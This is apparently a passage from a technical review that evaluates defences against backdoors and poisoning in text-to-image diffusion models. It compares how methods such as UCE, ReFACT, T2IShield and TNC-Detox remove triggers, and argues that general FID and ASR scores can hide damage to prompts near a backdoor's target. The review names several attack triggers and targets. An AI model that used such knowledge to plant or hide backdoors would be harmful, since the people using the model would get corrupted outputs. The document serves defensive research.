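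For "mb pen", PEPPER raised FID by 25.9 points. The researchers' explanation would be largely right if the style phrases alone raised FID by 20 points and the images still showed what the captions asked for. It would be wrong if replacing the main words caused most of the increase and the requested objects often disappeared. The separate increases needn't add up to 25.9, because some changes may cancel or reinforce one another.

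The attack success rate (ASR) results don't show whether the defence preserved image quality or prompt meaning, because CLIP and GPT-4o checked only whether the backdoor's target appeared. When the trigger is "beautiful car" and the target is a Chow Chow, a picture of a horse-drawn chariot counts as a successful defence because it contains no dog.

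## Trials of defences that change the model's weights

Rewriting prompts leaves the backdoor in the model, so anyone who bypasses the rewriting can still trigger it. Changing the weights can remove the backdoor, but it can also degrade benign images, because the model uses the same weights to generate them. In the published trials, some repairs barely changed the FID of benign images, while others raised it by more than 300 points.

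### How a repair spreads to ordinary images

One way to remove a backdoor is to edit the model so that it treats the trigger as if it were nothing at all. A cross-attention layer multiplies the embedding $c$ of each word by a matrix $W$. To erase a trigger with embedding $c_t$, the defender needs a new matrix $W'$ that gives the trigger the output $W$ gave for an empty prompt, $c_0$. The smallest change that does this is

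$$W' = W + \frac{W(c_0 - c_t)\,c_t^\top}{\|c_t\|^2}.$$

The output for any other word $c$ then moves by

$$W'c - Wc = \frac{c_t \cdot c}{\|c_t\|^2}\,W(c_0 - c_t).$$

Here $W(c_0 - c_t)$ is the shift meant for the trigger. If another word's embedding has the same length as the trigger's and a cosine similarity of 0.5 to it, that word gets half the shift. A word gets no shift only if its embedding is at right angles to the trigger's. An editing method can add conditions that protect other words, but someone has to choose those words.

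Pruning deletes channels, which are groups of weights that each compute one feature. A channel that responds to the trigger may also help to draw fur or edges, so deleting it can make later images worse. Defenders therefore usually retrain the pruned model to make up for the loss. However, retraining on a small set of images pulls the weights towards those images and may spoil subjects the set doesn't include.

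### Erasing the trigger as a concept

T2IShield, by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), first flags prompts in which the cross-attention maps of all the words look alike, a pattern that the trigger produces in some attacks. It then splits a flagged prompt in half, generates an image from each half, and keeps the half whose image still resembles the original, repeating this until a single token remains. A two-word trigger such as "beautiful dog" may stop working once it is split, and T2IShield would then treat the prompt as a false alarm.

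The last step erases the token by aligning it with an empty prompt. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tried two existing editing methods for this. UCE, from *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, changes the cross-attention layers, and ReFACT changes the text encoder.

*T2IShield* tested 16 triggers with 100 prompts each. It measured the attack success rate (ASR) and used CLIP to measure how closely the image from a triggered prompt resembled the image from the same prompt without its trigger. The table averages the paper's results over the eight triggers for each attack.

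| Attack | Measure | No defence | UCE | ReFACT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | ASR | 0.95 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rickrolling | Similarity to benign image | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| VillanDiffusion | ASR | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| VillanDiffusion | Similarity to benign image | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.80 |

UCE and ReFACT scored equally well on ASR against Rickrolling, but the images produced after UCE were hardly any closer to the user's request than the backdoor's target had been. Against VillanDiffusion, UCE left three triggers, including "coffee" and "kitty", working every time. Wang, Zhang and colleagues suggest that UCE struggles because concept editing was designed for meaningful words, such as the names of objects and artists' styles, whereas many triggers are meaningless tokens.

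The similarity score is a stricter test than ASR, but it has a flaw when the trigger is an ordinary word. The comparison image is generated from the prompt with the trigger removed, so if the trigger is "coffee", a model scores best if it ignores that word, even when the user wants a picture of coffee.

All the images in this test came from prompts that had contained a trigger, and the study reports no FID, so it provides no evidence about ordinary prompts. In the PEPPER trials, T2IShield sharply raised FID on benign prompts for one trigger. T2IShield's main result, disabling 99% of triggered samples, applies only after it has found the right token. Its F1 score for finding the token, which accounts for both missed triggers and false alarms, was 0.86.

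### Measuring benign and triggered images separately

Wang, Gu and colleagues did test their defence, TNC-Defense, on ordinary prompts. It relies on temporal noise consistency, meaning that the network's noise prediction normally changes little from one denoising step to the next. In the attacks they studied, a triggered prompt makes the prediction jump abnormally at certain steps. One part of the defence, TNC-Detox, retrains the network only at those steps.

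TNC-Detox needs one flagged prompt and doesn't need to know which words are the trigger. The language model DeepSeek-R1 writes 100 longer versions that contain the original prompt word for word. For each version, the defender generates one image with a trusted clean model and another with the backdoored model. The retraining then minimises

$$\|\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}, t, c) - \epsilon\|^2 + 0.1\,\cos\left(\epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{clean}}, t, c),\ \epsilon_\theta(x_{\text{poison}}, t, c)\right).$$

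The first term is ordinary diffusion training, with the clean model's image as the correct output for the triggered prompt. The second pushes the network's noise predictions for the two images apart, which disrupts the path to the target. Wang, Gu and colleagues expect the second term to reduce image quality somewhat. Training takes 50 steps and about three minutes on one A100, a data-centre processor.

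The evaluation uses two FIDs, both with the clean model's images as the reference set:

- $\mathrm{FID}_c$ compares the tested model with the clean model on benign prompts, so it measures side effects.
- $\mathrm{FID}_t$ compares them on triggered prompts, so it measures how far the images still are from what the clean model would have drawn.

The clean model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, is both the teacher for retraining and the reference for scoring. This favours TNC-Detox over UCE and ReFACT, which do not use that model's images.

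### Results for four attacks

The tests cover two versions of BadT2I that add a patch to the image. One uses an invisible character as its trigger, and the other uses the sentence "I like this photo." The third attack, EvilEdit, makes the model draw a zebra when the prompt contains "beautiful dog". The fourth is a personalisation attack that uses DreamBooth, which retrains a model on a few pictures of one object. Each cell gives $\mathrm{FID}_c$ followed by ASR.

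| Attack | No defence | ReFACT | UCE | TNC-Detox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadT2I, single token | 39.27; 1.000 | 39.39; 0.005 | 128.50; 0.008 | 43.52; 0.000 |
| BadT2I, sentence | 41.19; 1.000 | 41.18; 0.745 | 46.67; 0.001 | 46.62; 0.000 |
| EvilEdit | 36.28; 0.468 | 36.76; 0.373 | 112.40; 0.006 | 44.36; 0.040 |
| Personalisation | 54.80; 0.929 | 54.75; 0.817 | 73.27; 0.914 | 35.11; 0.020 |

ReFACT is the best choice against the single-token attack. It removed nearly all the patches and left $\mathrm{FID}_c$ almost unchanged. TNC-Detox also removed the remaining 0.5%, but it raised $\mathrm{FID}_c$ by about 4 points. UCE was just as effective against the patch, but its benign images were far from the clean model's.

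The rankings differ in the other rows. ReFACT has a lower $\mathrm{FID}_c$ than TNC-Detox in the sentence and EvilEdit tests too, but only because it changed so little that the backdoor survived. UCE and TNC-Detox tied on the sentence trigger. Against personalisation, UCE made the benign images worse and still left the target in 91% of triggered images. With a maximum acceptable ASR of 0.05, ReFACT passes one test, UCE three and TNC-Detox all four.

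TNC-Detox raised $\mathrm{FID}_c$ by 4.3, 5.4 and 8.1 points in the first three attack tests and lowered it by 19.7 in the fourth. The mean over the four attacks barely changed, from 42.89 with no defence to 42.40. In the fourth test, DreamBooth had already moved the benign images away from the clean model's, and the retraining, which used the clean model's pictures, apparently moved them back. The mean therefore understates the side effects of TNC-Detox against the other three attacks.

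### Which differences are large enough to trust

For each attack, the evaluation draws 500 benign and 500 triggered prompts from COCO. An attack success rate (ASR) measured on 500 images must be a multiple of 0.002, but the table includes 0.005 and 0.745, so at least some results must come from a different number of images. Even with 1,000 images per set, the covariance matrix for FID's 2,048 features could not have full rank. Wang, Gu and colleagues report neither a noise floor nor the spread over repeated runs.

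*DiffSafeMerge* (Zhang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of how much FID varies between seeds. It tested models without text prompts and reported each of three seeds separately. With 1,024 images per seed, the highest and lowest FIDs for the same test were usually less than 1.5 points apart, but in one case 5.1 apart. With 256 images per seed, the gap ranged from 3.0 to 10.4. These models and images are very different from Stable Diffusion's, so the figures are only a guide.

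By that standard, UCE's increases of 89 and 76 points are far beyond random variation. The changes of 18 to 20 points in the personalisation test are probably real. The increases of 4 to 8 points after TNC-Detox are small enough that different seeds can produce them.

Wang, Gu and colleagues may have reused the same seeds for each model, since ReFACT changed $\mathrm{FID}_c$ by less than 0.5 in all four tests, which would be very unlikely with fresh seeds. If so, the increases after TNC-Detox reflect real changes in the images, but the new ones may be just as good. If the noise floor is 60, a rise from 39 to 44 may not indicate any damage.

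The DreamBooth attack suggests that the same explanation does not cover UCE. In a separate test in *BackdoorDM* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), that attack changed benign images drastically, with an LPIPS of 0.59, where 0 means identical pictures. Yet its $\mathrm{FID}_c$ in the table above is only 54.80. If replacing the pictures almost completely raises $\mathrm{FID}_c$ no higher than that, UCE's scores of 112 and 128 almost certainly include damage. Measuring a noise floor on the same prompts would test this directly.

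### More training removes more of the backdoor

For the sentence trigger, Wang, Gu and colleagues also retrained the network at every denoising step instead of only the abnormal ones, and varied the length of training:

| Method | Training steps | ASR | $\mathrm{FID}_c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0 | 1.000 | 41.19 |
| All denoising steps | 50 | 0.418 | 44.73 |
| All denoising steps | 100 | 0.052 | 46.96 |
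| All denoising steps | 200 | 0.003 | 50.62 |
| Abnormal steps only | 50 | 0.000 | 46.62 |

Each increase in training length lowered ASR and raised $\mathrm{FID}_c$. A single difference of 2 or 4 points would be weak evidence, but four scores would fall in this order by chance only one time in 24. The steady increase makes it more likely that retraining moves benign images away from the clean model's.

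The table also shows why a defence's results should be published for more than one setting. A developer could stop at 50 steps and advertise an $\mathrm{FID}_c$ of 44.73, or continue to 200 and advertise an ASR of 0.003. The fairest measure of what the targeting achieved is the comparison at a similar ASR, where restricting the training to abnormal steps lowered $\mathrm{FID}_c$ by 4 points. The exact difference is uncertain because each setting was run only once.

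Another comparison tests the effect of the term that pushes the two noise predictions apart. Adding this term lowered ASR from between 0.187 and 0.544 across the four attacks to 0.04 or below. $\mathrm{FID}_c$ rose by about 3 to 4 points for the sentence trigger and EvilEdit, but fell slightly for the single token and by 4 points for personalisation.

### What the score on triggered prompts adds

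$\mathrm{FID}_t$ can show when a defence removes the target without restoring the requested image. Against EvilEdit, UCE cut ASR from 0.468 to 0.006, but $\mathrm{FID}_t$ fell only from 134.46 to 116.13. Wang, Gu and colleagues explain that EvilEdit had overwritten the meaning of "beautiful dog" and UCE then aligned the phrase with an empty prompt, so it no longer specified anything to draw. TNC-Detox reached an $\mathrm{FID}_t$ of 60.09, which suggests its images were much closer to the clean model's dogs.

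This works because every triggered prompt in the test is for a picture of a beautiful dog. If the subject is wrong in all the pictures, the average features move by the full distance between the two subjects, compared with 3% of it in the engineers' test.

$\mathrm{FID}_t$ is much less useful when the target is small. ReFACT removed the BadT2I patch from 99.5% of images in the single-token test, but $\mathrm{FID}_t$ fell only from 54.41 to 53.12. Adding or removing a patch evidently has little effect on the Inception features. UCE removed almost as many patches, but $\mathrm{FID}_t$ rose to 75.22 because the rest of the picture had changed.

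Neither score checks whether each image matches its own prompt, and the evaluation has no CLIP score, question-answering test or human rating to do so. The benign prompts for EvilEdit also exclude dogs, so every tested prompt that mentions a dog contains "beautiful dog". If TNC-Detox had left the model drawing cats for the word "dog", as in the engineers' model, $\mathrm{FID}_c$ would not have changed.

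### Earlier work on models without prompts

Many earlier defences protect models that take no text and generate pictures like those in their training set. The trigger is a pattern the attacker adds to the starting noise. These models have no prompt to match, so FID against the training images covers more of what their users want than it does for text-to-image models.

Elijah (An and colleagues, 2024) was the first defence designed for diffusion models, according to *A Unified Framework Based on Distribution Shift Modeling* (2026). Elijah searches for a noise pattern that shifts the model's prediction as a trigger would. If it finds one, it retrains the model to make the same predictions with and without the pattern, using real images to preserve quality.

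The 2026 paper introduces DIFFDEFEND, which replaces the real images with a frozen copy of the backdoored model. During retraining, the network must match the copy's predictions for ordinary noise, whether or not the trigger is present. The paper reports that FID changed by less than 0.05. Such a small change is plausible because the training directly penalises any change to benign behaviour. The same penalty also preserves any damage the attack did to benign images.

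*Diff-Cleanse* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) removes the backdoor by pruning. It first reconstructs a trigger by searching for a pattern that makes the generated images unusually alike. It then estimates how much each channel matters for ordinary and for triggered images, and deletes the 1% to 2% of channels whose importance differs most between the two. Finally, it retrains the model on a small set of images, penalising departures from the unpruned model's predictions.

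Their main comparison gives the change in FID, averaged over groups of models, instead of the scores before and after:

| Attack and model group | Change in ASR | Change in FID, Diff-Pruning | Change in FID, Diff-Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadDiffusion, CIFAR-10 | −1.00 | +8.37 | +3.50 |
| BadDiffusion, CelebA-HQ | −1.00 | +8.03 | +3.14 |
| VillanDiffusion, latent diffusion model | −0.96 | +6.45 | +3.83 |
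| TrojDiff, CIFAR-10, DDIM sampler | −0.91 | +8.49 | +2.84 |

Diff-Pruning removes the channels that matter least for ordinary images, without looking for the trigger. It had to delete 7% to 13% of the channels before the backdoor disappeared. Finding the channels that respond to the trigger therefore reduced the damage by roughly half or more.

An increase of 3.5 is hard to judge without the starting score. Lin and colleagues measured an FID of 18.21 for a CIFAR-10 model with the BadDiffusion backdoor. If the models that Jiang, Xiao and colleagues tested started near that level, Diff-Cleanse raised their FID by about 19%, which is more than the "minimal compromise" their paper describes. From a starting score of 60, the same increase would be about 6%.

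### Merging models when one may carry a backdoor

People often combine two versions of a model by averaging their weights, and one version may carry a backdoor. Zhang and colleagues' defence for this case, DiffSafeMerge, tests how each block of weights in each version responds to artificial disturbances, such as patches and added noise. It then moves suspicious blocks back towards a trusted original. To protect quality, it picks the strongest correction that raises the denoising loss (the error in predicting noise) by no more than 2%.

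The models generate CIFAR-10 pictures or CelebA-HQ portraits without prompts. The table shows all four merges in which the backdoor survived plain averaging, and four of the ten in which it didn't. The scores before and after use the same seed.

| Pictures | Attack | Backdoored versions | ASR before → after | FID before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | BadMerging | One of two | 100% → 0% | 429.4 → 50.1 |
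| CIFAR-10 | BadMerging | Both | 100% → 0% | 434.3 → 59.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | VillanDiffusion | Both | 0.2% → 0% | 48.9 → 46.9 |
| CelebA-HQ | BadMerging | Both | 48% → 0% | 141.4 → 141.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | BadDiffusion | One of two | 0% → 0% | 48.7 → 51.5 |
| CelebA-HQ | BadDiffusion | One of two | 0% → 0% | 93.2 → 63.8 |
| CelebA-HQ | BadMerging | One of two | 0% → 0% | 165.7 → 187.9 |
| CelebA-HQ | VillanDiffusion | One of two | 0% → 0% | 248.4 → 339.8 |

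On CIFAR-10, the average FID over eight merges fell from 143.6 to 50.2. Two merges account for all of that improvement. They had scored above 400, so they had evidently stopped producing normal pictures even without a trigger. The average for the other six rose slightly, from 47.6 to 48.6.

On CelebA-HQ, average FID rose from 152.8 to 166.2. The worst result was for VillanDiffusion with one backdoored version. Averaging had already eliminated the backdoor in that case, and the defence then raised FID by 91 points. The three seeds gave similar FIDs (339.82, 338.42 and 341.67), so the result was not due to an unlucky sample. Ordinary retraining on clean images also gave an ASR of zero in that case, with an FID of 81.8.

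The limit on denoising loss should have prevented such damage, but this merge stayed within it. The limit may have failed partly because DiffSafeMerge estimates the loss from only four CelebA-HQ images. The loss also measures the error at single steps, and small errors can accumulate over the 1,000 steps that generate an image. A nearly unchanged denoising loss is therefore not enough to show that a defence leaves images intact.

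Zhang and colleagues report that all the benign images were "valid" in 25 configurations, but they don't define the term. Their detailed results also cover 25 configurations, including one with an FID of 438.31. If these are the same 25, a configuration's images can all count as valid and still be extremely poor.

The paper also reports that DiffSafeMerge has the lowest average FID among methods that completely removed the backdoor on both sets of pictures. The only other method to do so was ANP, a form of pruning, with average FIDs of 243.4 and 418.0. Measured by ASR alone, ANP was perfect, which is why these tests also need FID.

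Even without prompts, FID does not measure whether a merged model keeps the improvements from the versions it combines. In one CIFAR-10 test, discarding both versions and keeping the trusted original gave an FID of 52.35, better than the 57.11 for DiffSafeMerge. The original has no backdoor, but it also lacks the improvements that people wanted from the merge. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that keeping the original isn't a useful merge. To show that DiffSafeMerge produces a useful one, they would need to test the abilities that each version contributed.

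### What a common protocol can fix

These trials differ in their reference sets, image counts, attacks and models, so their FIDs can't be used to rank the defences. Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM to put attacks and defences through the same tests. It includes nine attacks and four defences, among them T2IShield, Elijah and a 2024 method by Chew and colleagues. Most of the text-to-image tests use Stable Diffusion 1.5 and COCO captions, and the attacks that replace an object all turn a dog into a cat.

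For benign prompts, the protocol measures CLIP score, LPIPS and an accuracy score from GPT-4o as well as FID. The accuracy score is based on questions, as in TIFA. GPT-4o turns each detail of the prompt into a yes-or-no question and answers it from the image. Lin and colleagues assess a defence by how these same measures change.

Their results for attacked models with no defence show what the combination can reveal:

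| Attack | FID | LPIPS | CLIP score | GPT-4o accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling | 19.25 | 0.175 | 27.02 | 83.4% |
| BadT2I | 17.95 | 0.213 | 27.30 | 83.9% |
| Textual Inversion | 18.44 | 0.006 | 27.36 | 84.3% |
| DreamBooth | 38.25 | 0.588 | 24.37 | 70.9% |
| EvilEdit | 17.67 | 0.178 | 27.32 | 83.0% |

DreamBooth seriously damaged benign images by all four measures. Because the CLIP score and accuracy fell too, the high FID can't be dismissed as a harmless change of style. The TNC-Defense trial had no such evidence to help interpret its $\mathrm{FID}_c$.

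The smaller differences are hard to interpret. The table has no noise floor or margins of error, and with a common protocol, readers must still judge how large a loss is acceptable. Averages over general COCO captions can also hide damage to how the model handles a single word. GPT-4o writes and answers its questions in one run for each image, so the questions may differ between images made before and after a defence.

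The reference set can also make a perfect repair look harmful. Textual Inversion barely changed benign images (LPIPS 0.006), so its FID of 18.44 should be close to the clean model's. EvilEdit had a lower, and therefore better, FID of 17.67. A defence that restored all of the clean model's images after EvilEdit would therefore raise FID by about 0.8.

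## Audits of prompts close to the backdoor's target

Most trials of defences on text-to-image models use general captions to test benign images, and few of these captions mention any one subject or style. A defended model could therefore fail on one subject every time and barely change the average. To find such damage, an evaluator has to choose prompts that the damage is likely to affect, such as those close in meaning to the backdoor's trigger or target.

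### How a general average hides local damage

Suppose 1% of the benign captions ask for a black-and-white photograph, and a model gets all of those wrong. Suppose also that the clean model's images have a variance of 1 along one direction in the Inception feature space. Each wrong image moves 10 units along that direction, a squared distance of 100, and the other 99% of images do not move.

With the clean model's images as the reference, the mean moves by 0.1, which adds $0.1^2 = 0.01$ to FID. The variance rises to $1 + 0.01 \times 0.99 \times 100 = 1.99$, which adds $(\sqrt{1.99} - 1)^2 \approx 0.17$. FID therefore rises by about 0.18, compared with 100 if every image had moved by the same amount.

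The increase would be even smaller along a direction in which images already vary a lot, at about 0.012 for an original variance of 100. In the DiffSafeMerge trial, which used about 1,000 images per set, changing only the seed often moved FID by several tenths of a point or more.

Averaging the CLIP score over all captions also dilutes the damage. If 1% of the images are wrong and each loses 0.10 on the unscaled measure, about a third of a typical score, the average falls by 0.001. Generating images for more captions reduces the random error but doesn't change the affected share.

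*Nightshade* (2023) describes a poisoning attack in which altered training images teach a model the wrong picture for an ordinary word such as "dog". Unlike a backdoor, the attack has no hidden trigger, but its damage also spreads to related words, such as "puppy" and "husky". The table shows how often SDXL, a larger version of Stable Diffusion, drew something other than the requested concept after training on 100 poisoned images. Distances are between text embeddings.

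| Distance from the poisoned concept | Number of concepts | Wrong images |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 85% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% |

The model failed most requests for the 19 concepts at or near the poisoned one, but its error rate averaged over all 2,000 concepts is only 6.1%. That average would look normal, because the clean models in the same study had error rates of up to 8% on a smaller set of concepts. FID did rise when the damage was widespread, from 15.0 to 28.5 after the researchers poisoned 100 separate concepts.

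### Testing a backdoored model near its target

Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, looked for this kind of local damage in backdoored models. Their main test used the version of Rickrolling that adds an attribute to the image. They altered the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.4 so that a trigger would make the picture black and white. When they prompted the model with "a black and white photo of a cat", without the trigger, it produced a colour image of a cat.

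Tests on general captions had shown little sign of such a problem. Struppek and colleagues used 10,000 COCO captions to compute FID and another 10,000 to compare the altered text embeddings with the clean ones. For backdoors that add an attribute, both measures stayed roughly constant, even with 32 backdoors in one encoder.

Chen and Zhu instead wrote 120 prompts about the target by combining 20 subjects with six descriptions, such as "grayscale photo" and "monochrome photo". Another 120 control prompts paired the same subjects with neutral descriptions, such as "studio photo". None of the 240 prompts contained the trigger.

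Their framework, SEMAD (Semantic Alignment and Drift), makes two measurements. The semantic drift score shows how far the attack has moved a prompt's embedding:

$$\mathrm{SDS}(x) = 1 - \cos\left(f_{\text{clean}}(x), f_{\text{backdoored}}(x)\right),$$

where $f$ is the text encoder's output for prompt $x$. A score of 0 means that the embedding still points in the same direction. For the other measurement, they generated an image from each model with the same seed, scored both with an unaltered copy of CLIP, and took the difference for each prompt.

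The average drift for target prompts was 9.43 times that for controls when the target was the black-and-white style, 3.17 times when it was blur and 1.50 times when it was a dog. These ratios show where the embeddings moved most, but they don't show how much the images changed. Drift scores of 0.00943 and 0.001 would give the same ratio as 0.943 and 0.1.

The CLIP differences are better evidence of harm to users. For the black-and-white backdoor, CLIP scores fell significantly more on the target prompts than on the controls ($t = -3.61$, $p < 0.001$). The worst losses reached about 0.10, compared with a typical clean score of 0.30. Chen and Zhu describe this as a 33.4% drop, but that figure applies to the worst-affected prompts rather than the average prompt.

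With 120 prompts in each group, the $t$ value corresponds to an average gap of roughly 0.47 standard deviations. If the CLIP differences had a standard deviation of 0.03, the target prompts would have lost about 0.014 more than the controls.

The $p$-value probably makes the result look more certain than it is, because the test treats the prompts as independent. Two of the six descriptions, "black and white photo" and "black-and-white photo", differ only in their hyphens, and the same 20 subjects recur throughout. Some of the loss on black-and-white prompts might also come from fine-tuning of any kind. Chen and Zhu fine-tuned a clean encoder on ordinary captions to see what harmless training would do, but they tested it only on general prompts.

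### Weaker effects for objects and single tokens

When the target was a dog, prompts about puppies, huskies and other dogs did no worse on average than the controls ($t = 0.21$, $p = 0.83$). A test of this size could still miss a loss of about a fifth of a standard deviation.

Chen and Zhu argue that the average hides severe failures for a few dog prompts. They compare the CLIP changes at the bottom of each group:

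| Share of prompts with a larger loss | Loss for controls | Loss for dog prompts | Extra loss for dog prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0126 | 0.0185 | 0.0059 |
| 5% | 0.0229 | 0.0261 | 0.0032 |
| 1% | 0.0423 | 0.0415 | −0.0008 |

This is weak evidence of severe failures. The gaps are at most 0.006, and the controls did slightly worse at the 1% level. If each group had 120 prompts, the 5% figure depends on about six of them and the 1% figure on one or two.

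Attacking an object word can damage related prompts. *Nightshade* found extensive damage to prompts related to "dog", although it used a different attack. Chen and Zhu reproduced that attack with 100 mislabelled pet photographs, and CLIP scores for cat prompts fell after they poisoned "dog".

Textual Inversion caused almost no loss. This attack trains the embedding of one new token and leaves the rest of the encoder unchanged, so a prompt without that token should produce the same embedding as before and, with the same seed, the same image. Chen and Zhu saw a few losses, which may reflect small differences between runs of the software.

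All these tests concern attacks on encoders. Chen and Zhu leave attacks on the denoising network, such as BadT2I and EvilEdit, for future work.

### Why damage gathers around the target

Rickrolling trains the encoder with two competing goals. One pulls the embeddings of triggered prompts towards the target's embedding, and the other keeps the embeddings of ordinary captions where they were. The training averages the second goal over general captions, so rare kinds of caption have little effect on it, as in the evaluation. If few captions mention black-and-white photographs, moving their embeddings raises the training loss only slightly.

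Chen and Zhu describe the result as a local stretching of the embedding space. If $\Delta f(x)$ is the change in a prompt's embedding, then for a prompt a small step $\delta$ from the target prompt $x_0$,

$$\Delta f(x_0 + \delta) \approx \Delta f(x_0) + J\delta.$$

The matrix $J$ describes how quickly the change varies from one prompt to the next. If $J$ is large, the change at the target, $\Delta f(x_0)$, may be small even though the change at nearby prompts is large.

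To test this, they swapped one description for another, such as "grayscale photo" for "monochrome photo", and divided the difference between the two prompts' embedding changes by the original distance between the prompts. The ratios were generally higher for black-and-white prompts than for controls. The differences also lay mostly along a few directions, which could explain why so many prompts about one style get worse results together. For the dog backdoor, the changes were spread over more directions.

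### Do trigger-focused defences leave the damage in place?

Chen and Zhu argue that removing the trigger doesn't repair this damage. Defences such as *T2IShield* make the trigger behave like an empty prompt. A request for a black-and-white cat doesn't contain the trigger, so its embedding after the defence should be about the same as before:

$$f_{\text{defended}}(x) \approx f_{\text{backdoored}}(x).$$

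If the backdoored encoder gave that request the wrong embedding, the defended one will too. The attack success rate (ASR) can then fall to 0 while the damage remains. This argument is plausible, but Chen and Zhu did not run a defence to test it.

Results from Wang, Gu and colleagues show that the assumption holds better for some editing methods than others. Against the single-token BadT2I attack, ReFACT hardly changed FID on benign prompts, as expected of a defence that doesn't affect those prompts, but UCE more than tripled it. However, BadT2I doesn't alter the text encoder, so neither method had encoder damage to repair. The prompts were also general COCO captions.

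UCE does not change the encoder, so the semantic drift score would be the same before and after UCE, even if the images became much worse. An audit of such a defence therefore has to examine the images.

Erasing a trigger this way could add to the damage near the target. Rickrolling works by giving a triggered prompt nearly the same embedding as a prompt that names the target. An edit in the cross-attention layers also shifts words similar to the trigger, so it could shift "black and white" by much of the amount meant for the trigger. The defended model might then ignore requests for that style.

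Some defences could reproduce a backdoor's errors on trigger-free prompts because they use the backdoored model's own responses as training targets. *Sealing The Backdoor* (Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues, 2025) retrains the denoising network so that its response to a triggered prompt matches the backdoored model's response to the same prompt without the trigger. This assumes those trigger-free responses are correct. If the backdoored model draws a colour photograph when someone asks for a black-and-white one, the retraining uses that mistake as a target.

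The test of the method used 100 random prompts and BadT2I attacks that add a patch or turn pictures black and white. Against the black-and-white attack, the best version removed the effect from 93% of triggered images. CLIP-IQA, a measure of image quality, rose from 0.702 before the repair to 0.716 after it. But a model that had lost the ability to make black-and-white pictures would score 100% on removal, and its colour pictures could still have excellent quality. A few prompts asking for black-and-white pictures would expose the loss.

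### Evidence from concept erasure

Researchers who erase concepts from clean models have more directly studied the damage to prompts close to the erased concept. Their results matter here because T2IShield uses their editing methods to remove triggers.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, erased one concept at a time and tested 25 concepts from five groups, such as dog breeds and musical instruments, with 500 images for each concept. Mapping "English springer" to an empty prompt removed that breed but also made the model much worse at related breeds. It left most unrelated concepts unaffected. A closely related replacement, such as another spaniel, preserved the other concepts better.

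The model got worse at drawing two concepts, "bell cote" and "oboe", no matter what the researchers erased. The original model had drawn them correctly only about 60% of the time. An audit should therefore include some unrelated subjects that the model already often gets wrong, because a defence may damage those first.

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark of over 100 concepts, with more than ten prompts per concept and ten seeds per prompt. The table gives the share of images in which CLIP recognised the requested concept. The researchers did not intend to erase the nearby concepts.

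| Model | Erased objects | Nearby objects | Nearby artists' styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% |

UCE harmed nearby objects the least, but it also erased the least. All three methods harmed nearby styles more than nearby objects, as in Chen and Zhu's tests.

An image can show a recognisable object and still be of poor quality. After Amara and colleagues erased "cat" with UCE, the score for freedom from visible flaws on related concepts fell from 87.7 to 72.4, as measured by a model trained on human feedback. People comparing images of related concepts also preferred the quality of the original model's images.

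Protecting nearby concepts can weaken the erasure. When Amara and colleagues added animals such as tigers and panthers to the list of concepts to preserve, the erased concept "cat" gradually reappeared. A defender who protects words near a trigger should therefore measure the attack success rate again.

By 2026, erasure research included separate tests of nearby concepts. *Neighbor-Aware Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) sets separate goals for the erased concept, its neighbours and unrelated prompts, and *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) also distinguishes related from unrelated concepts. However, *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) finds that most benchmarks do little to test similar but distinct concepts.

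No 2026 study appears to have audited prompts close to the backdoor's target on a clean model, its backdoored version and a defended version together. Wang, Gu and colleagues come closest. They apply erasure methods to backdoored models and compare the results with a clean model, but they do not test benign prompts near the target separately.

### An audit of all three models

Take the EvilEdit backdoor that turns "beautiful dog" into a zebra. An audit could use these groups of prompts:

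| Group | Examples | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Near the trigger | "a dog", "a pretty dog", "a beautiful cat" | The model still draws zebras, or can no longer draw dogs |
| Near the target | "a zebra", "a horse", "a striped blanket" | The defence has damaged zebras or similar subjects |
| Unrelated | "a lighthouse", "an oboe" | The defence has caused wider damage |

The evaluator should use a clean text encoder to choose the nearby prompts, because an altered one may place the trigger next to the target. Testing prompts at several distances from the target, as *Nightshade* did, would also help show how far any damage spreads.

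Audits should check images generated from prompts near the trigger for the backdoor's target as well as the requested subject. *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an attack triggered by a range of meanings instead of fixed words. The attack had a 100% attack success rate (ASR) on differently worded prompts with the same meaning, so a defence that blocked one wording could leave others able to trigger the backdoor.

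For each prompt, the evaluator generates images from all three models with the same seeds. If $s$ is the score for how well an image matches its prompt, the remaining damage is

$$s_{\text{defended}} - s_{\text{clean}} = (s_{\text{backdoored}} - s_{\text{clean}}) + (s_{\text{defended}} - s_{\text{backdoored}}).$$

The first bracket is the attack's effect and the second is the defence's. Suppose prompts near the target average 0.30 with the clean model and 0.27 with the backdoored one. A defended score of 0.27 would support Chen and Zhu's argument that the damage remains. A score of 0.30 would suggest that the defence had repaired it, and 0.24 would mean that the defence had doubled the loss. Without a clean copy of the model, a defender can still measure the defence's effect but can't tell how much damage the attack did.

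A direct check for the feature at risk, where one exists, is better than CLIP. For example, software can detect whether a picture contains colour, and an image classifier can detect a zebra. Computing FID separately for each group would avoid the dilution, but a group may have too few images for a reliable score.

With 120 prompts per group and ten seeds per prompt, the audit needs 10,800 images across the three models, about as many as an FID test with 10,000 captions needs for one model.

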